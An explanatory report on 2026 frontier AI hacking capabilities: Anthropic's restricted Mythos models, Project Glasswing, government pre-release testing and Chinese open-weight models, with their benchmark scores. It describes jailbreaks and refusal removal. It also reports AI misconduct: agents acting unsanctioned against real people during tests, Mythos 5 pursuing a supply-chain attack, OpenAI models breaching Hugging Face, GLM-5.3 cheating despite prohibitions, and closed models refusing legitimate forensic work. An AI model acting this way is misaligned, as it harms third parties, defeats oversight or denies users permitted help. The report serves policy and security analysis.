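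The safety margin has meanwhile become less of a burden. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newer Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards as strong as its predecessor's. This combination is plausible if the classifiers have become more precise. The margin should also narrow as other models improve, because Anthropic intends to block only the discovery of flaws that widely available models cannot find.

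### Testing before release

The administration's executive order of 2 June, issued ten days before it imposed the export controls, called only for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) says this access could begin up to 30 days before release and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

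After the dispute, Anthropic made several voluntary commitments. When a model advances capabilities important to national security, the company will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. It will also notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for the government to test, and set aside computing power for joint research. Early access could let government testers look for simple rewordings like Amazon's before hundreds of millions of people can use a model, though they would probably not find every one. Anthropic says the US government, AISI and private testers had already helped test Fable 5 for thousands of hours before its launch.

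It is debatable how voluntary the framework is when the government can also force a company to withdraw a model. The White House has asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to delay recent releases, according to WIRED, and OpenAI at first limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer could refuse to take part, but after June it would have to consider what officials might do to its model if they learned of a jailbreak after launch.

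Developers also have no detailed public rules to follow. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about its AI testing framework in early November. WIRED notes that Congress had passed no specific safety requirements, although California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety reports and Illinois will soon require outside audits of their safety practices.

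## Claude Mythos Preview: how soon other laboratories matched a restricted model

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market. Two months later, it put the successor, Fable 5, on general sale behind guardrails, though that model had dangerous hacking skills. Withholding a model avoids most of the weaknesses of refusals and classifiers, because the public has no access to the model and so can't jailbreak it. But it doesn't stop other laboratories from building an equally capable one, and by one measure OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview within a month.

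### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills to its general ability to write and reason about code in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April. In the weeks before the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the widely used video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

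Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It decided not to sell the model generally until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new safeguards first on a less capable model.

In the meantime, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, it announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries. Many of these members work in power, water and healthcare. Companies controlled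 from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms bar them from all its models.

Anthropic withheld this level of capability from the public for only nine weeks. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Fable 5 went on sale a week later. On 6 October, Anthropic opened its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three access tiers.

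### "The Last Ones"

AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for a model to attack. The range imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines spread over four sections, according to TechInformed. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's 32 steps, which include scouting the network, stealing login details and moving from one machine to another. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

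AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for much of that lead. If they contributed 32 steps each, the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

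The range is easier to attack than a real company's network in important ways. Nobody defends it, it lacks common security tools, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access. But the test may understate the model's ability, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while results were still improving. At Anthropic's list prices, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500.

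AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. That range focuses on industrial control systems, and no model had finished it before.

### How soon OpenAI caught up

By early May, about four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete "The Last Ones". Its success rate of three in ten matched that of the first Mythos version. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills.

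Other tests show a larger gap. ExploitBench gives a model descriptions of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and scores how far it gets towards taking full control. ExploitGym asks a model to write working exploits for 898 known flaws in several kinds of software.

| Test | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
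| "The Last Ones", completed | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", completed | none | 3 of 10 | none |
| ExploitBench score, out of 100 | not reported | 57.2 | 40.7 |
| ExploitGym, working exploits | not reported | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 |

The difference between six and three completions of "The Last Ones" is weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models completed nine of 20 attempts between them, one would lead by at least three about 37% of the time. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to give small differences little weight. But Mythos Preview also did better on the other three tests, so its lead was probably real.

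Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing members received scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (one to five months). The central estimates put GPT-5.5 roughly four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview, although the intervals overlap.

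Epoch AI's review also explains why people disagreed about whether OpenAI had caught up. Some early comparisons used the first version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests that were too easy to show which model was better, because both scored near the maximum. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for example, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time.

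OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed in the summer. In July, AISI and CAISI compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with leading American models whose safeguards had been switched off. The Decoder reports that the American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The test setups may have differed slightly, since GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in this test and 21.4% in an earlier one, but that 3-point difference is too small to explain a 19-point gap. The average does not show how well any one company's models performed. By September, OpenAI was describing GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills in terms that closely resembled Anthropic's April description of Mythos Preview. Even by this stricter measure, OpenAI took about five months to match Mythos Preview, slightly less than the low end of Anthropic's range.

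There is less evidence for other companies. Epoch AI lists results from the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. Google has since released newer models, so its score mainly shows how far Gemini 3 Pro was behind Mythos Preview.

On 2 June, when GPT-5.5 was already out, Anthropic made its better-known forecast that "many other AI companies" would have models of this class in six to 12 months. That would take longer than one rival catching up. The forecast period began only this month and runs until June 2027, so OpenAI's quick success doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

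OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave less restricted access only to vetted defenders, so the model did not end containment by itself. But keeping these skills from attackers now depended on two companies' safeguards. By late July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, so containment also depended on how far open-weight models still lagged.

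### The case for a head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders time, the "adaptation buffer" that Toner describes. Even a short delay can do lasting good, because attackers who later get a similar model can't exploit flaws that have already been removed. This requires defenders to find the flaws, developers to fix them and users to install the fixes before the delay ends.

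Suppose Mythos Preview found a flaw on 7 April. In its 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that serious flaws found by the model took two weeks on average to patch, presumably not counting those still unpatched. The industry usually gives users about 45 days to install a patch before publishing details. On that schedule, most users would be safe by about 5 June, or by about 20 August if the developer took 90 days, the usual limit, to patch the flaw. An open-weight model that trailed by four to seven months would arrive between early August and early November, after most users had installed the two-week patch but possibly before they had installed the 90-day one.

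By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of all severities. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

It is less clear how many of these finds required Mythos Preview. Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a data transfer program. People had already checked its code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. The security company AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic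 showcased, though recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program. VulnCheck, another security company, noticed that developers had fixed some flaws before Anthropic reported them, possibly because someone else had found them.

Epoch AI thinks the practical gain came more from fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Users described similar benefits. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, told Insurance Journal (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) that the model scanned large amounts of code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false positives. Reducing false positives can matter as much as finding more flaws if the people who check reports are already overloaded.

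### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Many open-source software maintainers are volunteers, and several told Anthropic they were severely short of time. Some asked the company to slow down its reports. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the open-source flaws its models have found, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures from May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

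| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

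The true backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of those flaws may not be real. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed many duplicates before the November count, so the growth since May may be understated. However, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and about three quarters of them had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer.

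The evidence is more encouraging for large companies, which have paid staff to fix their own code. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that when an outside programme reported flaws to Glasswing firms, they fixed them as quickly as before. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But this result covers only flaws that the firms had fixed and made public. Mosk estimates that the 13 firms in the study disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing's wider membership found more than 10,000 serious ones in its first month or so. Many of those were still private, and they may take the longest to fix.

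### Thirteen members and 267 Chinese firms

Mosk mainly compares those 13 firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that could not join. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the members' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more a month for each member on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%.

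Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase was only about 40%. This estimate is also much less certain, since its conventional margin of error ranges from a slight decrease to a doubling.

Some of the difference may come from timing. Mosk ended the second comparison in May, when members had had official access for only two months, because some of the 26 firms might have joined Glasswing in June. Compared with February, members' disclosures were up by only about 27% in the first month and 68% in the second, even relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the later months showed larger gains. Another possible reason is that the large non-Chinese firms could use public American models, while Mosk treats the Chinese firms as limited to weaker domestic ones. The 120% may therefore include benefits that members got from GPT-5.5 or other American models.

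The harder problem is that Anthropic chose the members. It picked some of the world's largest software makers, gave them credits and encouraged them to search their code. Mosk found no significant divergence between the groups before members got the model, and no effect when he repeated the analysis with a pretend launch a year earlier. These checks make it unlikely that the members were already on a faster trend, but they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the money and attention that came with it.

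Records of who found each flaw suggest that Mythos Preview and something else both contributed to the increase. Flaws that members credited to their own teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32, which is the best sign that access to the model helped. But these account for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outside researchers, who did not have Mythos Preview, roughly tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. Some may have been using public AI models.

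More disclosures do not necessarily mean fewer attacks. The share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure, initially 1.4%, fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number exploited did not change significantly. Both before and after the launch, members disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If attackers exploit seven of 350 disclosed flaws, and disclosures then double while attackers exploit the same seven, the share falls from 2% to 1%.

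This doesn't show that the head start failed. Before the launch, attackers had probably prepared many of the exploits they used between April and September, so any benefit would take longer to appear. Mosk's counts are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall. But they suggest that publishing so many extra flaws did not lead to the large wave of attacks on members' products that people could reasonably have feared.

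### The defenders left out

Anthropic says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June. But its members' products are widely used, so one fix at Microsoft or Apple can protect a great many people who never had access.

Mosk's data give a rough idea of how far this protection extends. The 13 firms' products account for about 12% of all flaws disclosed since January 2024, and about 14% of those that were published before April 2026 and are known to have been exploited. Their share is about 39% among the exploited flaws listed by the US government's cybersecurity agency, which concentrates on threats to government networks. Anthropic therefore chose well for the attacks that most concern the US government. Most exploited flaws were still in other firms' software,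 though some of those firms may have been among the unnamed members.

Excluding Chinese firms also leaves people outside China exposed, because better security at Apple does little for someone in Europe with a Chinese router. The exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers take over in large numbers and combine into botnets.

Independent researchers may have filled a little of the gap. Mosk estimates that, after the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. One would expect this if members were finding the easier flaws first. But the fall in reports on members' code is small, about one flaw every two years for a typical researcher of this kind, and it may partly continue an earlier decline.

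### Unauthorised access

One of the reported leaks of Mythos was of a draft blog post, not the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes how a mistake in Anthropic's publishing system exposed the post before the launch. Rivals and attackers could learn from it roughly what Mythos could do, but it did not give them access to the model.

Bloomberg reported that an online group got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. This appears to be the only publicly known case of outsiders using the model. If the report is right, containment failed weeks before GPT-5.5 arrived. There is no public sign that anyone copied the weights, so the failure could at least be repaired.

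Approved users can also lose control of a model that has not leaked. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. In October, it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. AISI had permission to test the model, so a stricter list of approved users would not have prevented the incident.

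## Chinese open-weight models with strong hacking skills: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Anthropic and OpenAI can choose who uses their restricted models, but they can't control what other companies publish. Between June and August 2026, two Chinese companies released three models that anyone can download, each better at hacking than the one before. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, made GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.

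### GLM-5.2

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June. Axios said in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the model rivaled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at long, independent tasks and cost about half as much to run. The US government's testers at CAISI judged in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

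One of CAISI's main tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns up to 16 points, called flags, for stages that range from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like. The score is the percentage of all available flags that the model earns.

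GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. It solved 39.3% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. CAISI ran the American models without their classifiers, so the gap reflects ability, not blocked requests.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals separately and found that they depended on the wording of the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit but have no openly malicious framing, and GLM-5.2 refused none. Its training seems to have taught it to react to a stated motive, and attackers can leave their motive out of the request.

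The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

CAISI's finding in biology was milder. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the American ones. The two testers' results probably differ because they asked different things. A dual-use task also has a legitimate purpose, so a model has less reason to refuse it. CAISI graded only whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct.

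Refusal rates are less informative for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because users can remove the refusals. Even if GLM-5.2 had refused every request, that would barely have delayed a capable attacker. The rates matter more for people who lack the skill or patience to alter a model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results don't necessarily describe Z.ai's online service, where the company can add filters.

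Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it for hacking, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios. Baker added that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in real use weren't very good.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber skills, which gave defenders a few days' notice before the weights were due.

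Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. But it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. A model can score that high without completing an exploit because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. If all 16 flags are available for every flaw, a model that captures five each time scores 31%. A crash is of little use to most attackers, though partial work could save time for a skilled person who can complete the exploit.

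A score of zero out of 41 also leaves some doubt, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 about one time in 20.

On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. The two strongest closed models completed six and seven runs out of ten.

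A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, though on a real network the earlier failures might alert the defenders.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of these tests. There is less evidence about its abilities than about GLM-5.2's, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber skill on ExploitBench alone.

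### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company planned to publish them only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that these partners could use the model only in controlled environments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by publicly warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art.

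The delay resembled Project Glasswing but was much shorter. If a partner had used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw on the first day, and the developer had patched it in the average time for flaws found by Mythos Preview, the patch would have been ready at about the time the weights came out. Many users would not have installed it until weeks later.

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at finding flaws but trailed them at exploiting flaws. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of identifying and confirming known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. In a timed test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours therefore helped Mythos 5 much more, adding 66 tasks compared with 25 for GLM-5.3.

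The table shows how quickly open-weight models improved on ExploitBench. The scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 come from Z.ai, and the score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from the blogger jyn. The rest are from the government tests. Small differences mean little, because the testers may have set up the models differently.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June, open weights | 21.4% |
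| Kimi K3 | July, open weights | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | August, open weights | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, restricted | 57.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June, restricted | 78.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September, closed | 100% |

GLM-5.3 scored nearly as high as the model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell four months earlier. The best closed models had moved well ahead by then, and because Astra got a perfect score, ExploitBench can no longer measure their full lead over the open-weight models.

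GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were again close in Anthropic's own tests, which counted only complete exploits. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A month earlier, Kimi K3 had completed none of its 41 tasks; at GLM-5.3's rate, it would have completed about five. The change from partial to complete exploits matters more than the rise in the score, because someone without the skill to finish an exploit can use a complete one.

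On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in four of 100 tasks, on which GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed every time. Working with human researchers, it also found previously unknown flaws in a browser, in wireless and graphics drivers, and in software for network devices. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a Chrome exploit from public information about known flaws. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

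GLM-5.3's refusals gave little protection. Anthropic got around them with fairly simple techniques, then made an altered copy that refused less but did most ordinary tasks as well as the original. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think Z.ai's models are dangerous, but a separate test supports its findings. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found that GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained tasks.

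High scores on well-known code, perhaps including the 84.5% on CyberGym, may overstate how well a model would do on code it has never seen. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model often reconstructed the original code from memory, which could reveal what had changed. This contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and the model kept doing it even when Irregular explicitly prohibited it. Closed models use memorised code too, so the problem doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3 in a comparison.

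### Attacks built from security fixes

In a Firefox experiment that Epoch AI published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for all six releases tested, at about $1,000 each. The model can't have relied on memory, because Mozilla wrote the fixes after Z.ai had trained it.

The Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the six releases were published between 17 September and 26 October, and that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours to develop. A victim only had to visit a web page, and the attacker could then read files on their computer. Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying the same method on Chrome, enough for roughly 100 of the Firefox exploits, but it failed.

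The six successes are less impressive than they look because every exploit relied partly on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI had reported it. Without it, the model might have found another way in or failed on all six releases. The experiment therefore shows that GLM-5.3 could reliably attack Firefox that autumn, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would do against the next version.

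Speed matters here because attackers can exploit the flaw only until users receive the fix. Suppose that happens 14 days after the fix becomes public. An attacker who needs 10 days to turn the fix into an exploit has 4 days to use it, while one who needs 2 days has 12.

Every fix that Project Glasswing's members publish may therefore help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI advises shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and not releasing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine. A company like Mozilla can take steps to shorten that delay, but separating the fixes is harder when AI tools are reporting hundreds of flaws at a time.

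Closed models could already do similar work, but GLM-5.3 made the capability available for anyone to download. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and another eight from 21 patches for the core of Windows. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards switched off, but fewer. The Firefox results are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted individual patches and Epoch AI counted releases.

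### A downloadable model against a restricted one

An attacker with an exploit must still move through a network, find useful accounts and reach the data. In November, the AI testing company Vals compared open-weight and restricted models at this kind of work. According to Mediafax's summary of a WIRED report, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol available only through the company's restricted Daybreak programme met about 81% of the objectives, while a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%.

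Vals built two simulated company networks. In the first scenario, the model had to get into a network through a public website. In the second, it had to break into one company and use that access to reach another. "The Last Ones" starts later in an attack, when the model already has access to the network, and stays within one company. ExploitBench has no network. A model that is poor at writing browser exploits could therefore do well on Vals' scenarios if they offered easier ways in.

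In the harder scenario, which required a longer attack, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek met 21 (68%). The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the overall figures as averages of the two tests. If both tests counted equally, DeepSeek would have scored about 78% in the easier scenario and GPT-6 Sol about 75%. The eight-point overall gap would then combine a slight lead for DeepSeek in the easier scenario with a 19-point deficit in the harder one.

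GPT-6 Sol may not have been OpenAI's best model for these tasks. OpenAI gives more trusted customers access to specialised models. It reports that in the previous generation, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It introduced a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, similarly suggested that American laboratories may have stronger models they have not released, but thinks open-weight models can already contribute to advanced attacks.

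The models differed more in price than in performance. One attempt cost $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, so the price of one GPT-6 Sol attempt would buy about six to 23 DeepSeek attempts. Extra attempts help if the model fails through bad luck, but not if it lacks a skill that the attack requires.

AISI's summer tests illustrate that limit. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on "The Last Ones" would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best cyber models even then. DeepSeek did much better in Vals' tests, perhaps because Vals used a newer version or scenarios that suited the model better, but two simulated networks are too few to tell.

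### What defenders gain

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, is the strongest example of a defender who needed one. In July, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, breached the company while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with AI models hosted by other companies, but those models refused legitimate requests to analyse evidence of the attack. According to F5, it then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to go through the logs.

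Open weights helped Hugging Face in two ways. The model did the work instead of refusing it, and the logs, which might have helped another attacker, never left the company's control. A programme that gives verified defenders fewer restrictions could have prevented a closed model's refusals, but only if Hugging Face had joined before the breach. It would not have kept the logs under Hugging Face's control unless the closed model's developer had let the company run a private copy.

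Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Papadatos concludes that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities.

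The Hugging Face case only partly answers that objection. Reading logs is a less dangerous skill than building browser exploits, and GLM-5.2 was already good enough to do it. The case therefore supports making capable open-weight models available, but it gives weaker support for publishing every improvement in their ability to attack. Developers can't cleanly separate defensive skills from offensive ones, since a model that can investigate an attack also has some of the knowledge needed to carry one out.

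Open weights also make independent testing possible. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's cooperation, and Irregular could test the same version of GLM-5.3 that the public received. The Firefox experiment led Mozilla to close a serious flaw. Some research, including part of AISI's work on what happens inside models, requires the weights themselves.

Small security teams benefit from the low price and from not depending on a few heavily restricted services. But they take on work that a closed model's developer would do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and testing among the duties that pass to whoever runs the model.

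### Commercial use and possible limits

Companies outside the security industry have commercial reasons to use these models too. They are cheap to run, and AISI points out that users can adapt open-weight models to specific tasks.

If the US government thought the security risk too great, it could bar Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from sensitive infrastructure, and support American open-weight models as an alternative.

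Such a ban could protect users from faults in the models, and there is some evidence of those. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 ignored explicit instructions, which is a good reason not to give it control of a power station's computers without careful testing. GLM-5.2 did fairly well in tests of resistance to hijacking. CAISI tried 31 public attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed ones. A rule based on such tests would be more precise than one based on the developer's country, although tests may miss a weakness that someone has hidden.

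This policy would do much less to prevent misuse. Criminals can download GLM-5.3 without a federal contract, and a ban would not remove any copies. It could also deprive some defenders of a useful tool. Rayan Krishnan, the chief executive of Vals, argues that low prices help companies test and protect their own systems, and operators of sensitive infrastructure especially need to do this. Good American open-weight models would reduce this loss, but if they had equally strong hacking skills, attackers could download them too.

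Rules on publication would address misuse more directly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which developers would decide how open to make a model based on a rigorous risk assessment and evidence of its safety. Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3 resembled this approach in one respect, because trusted partners got the model first. But two weeks later the company published the weights, though the model could build complete browser exploits. Under a tiered system, that capability could have kept access limited to trusted partners.

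The US can't easily impose such a system on Chinese developers, and the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not yet cover open-weight models. China has its own rules for AI, but Graham Webster of Stanford University says they focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology. President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing human control over AI. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and its decision to delay GLM-5.3 appears to have been voluntary, so it could release its next model without a delay.

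## How many months open-weight models trail the frontier

In August 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored nearly as high on ExploitBench as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model Anthropic had announced four months earlier. This is an example of the lag between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates of the usual lag range from three to ten months, but they cover different skills, and researchers measure the lag in different ways.

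### Counting the months for GLM-5.2

A lag is a subtraction of dates:

lag = open-weight model's release date − earliest date on which a closed model reached the same score

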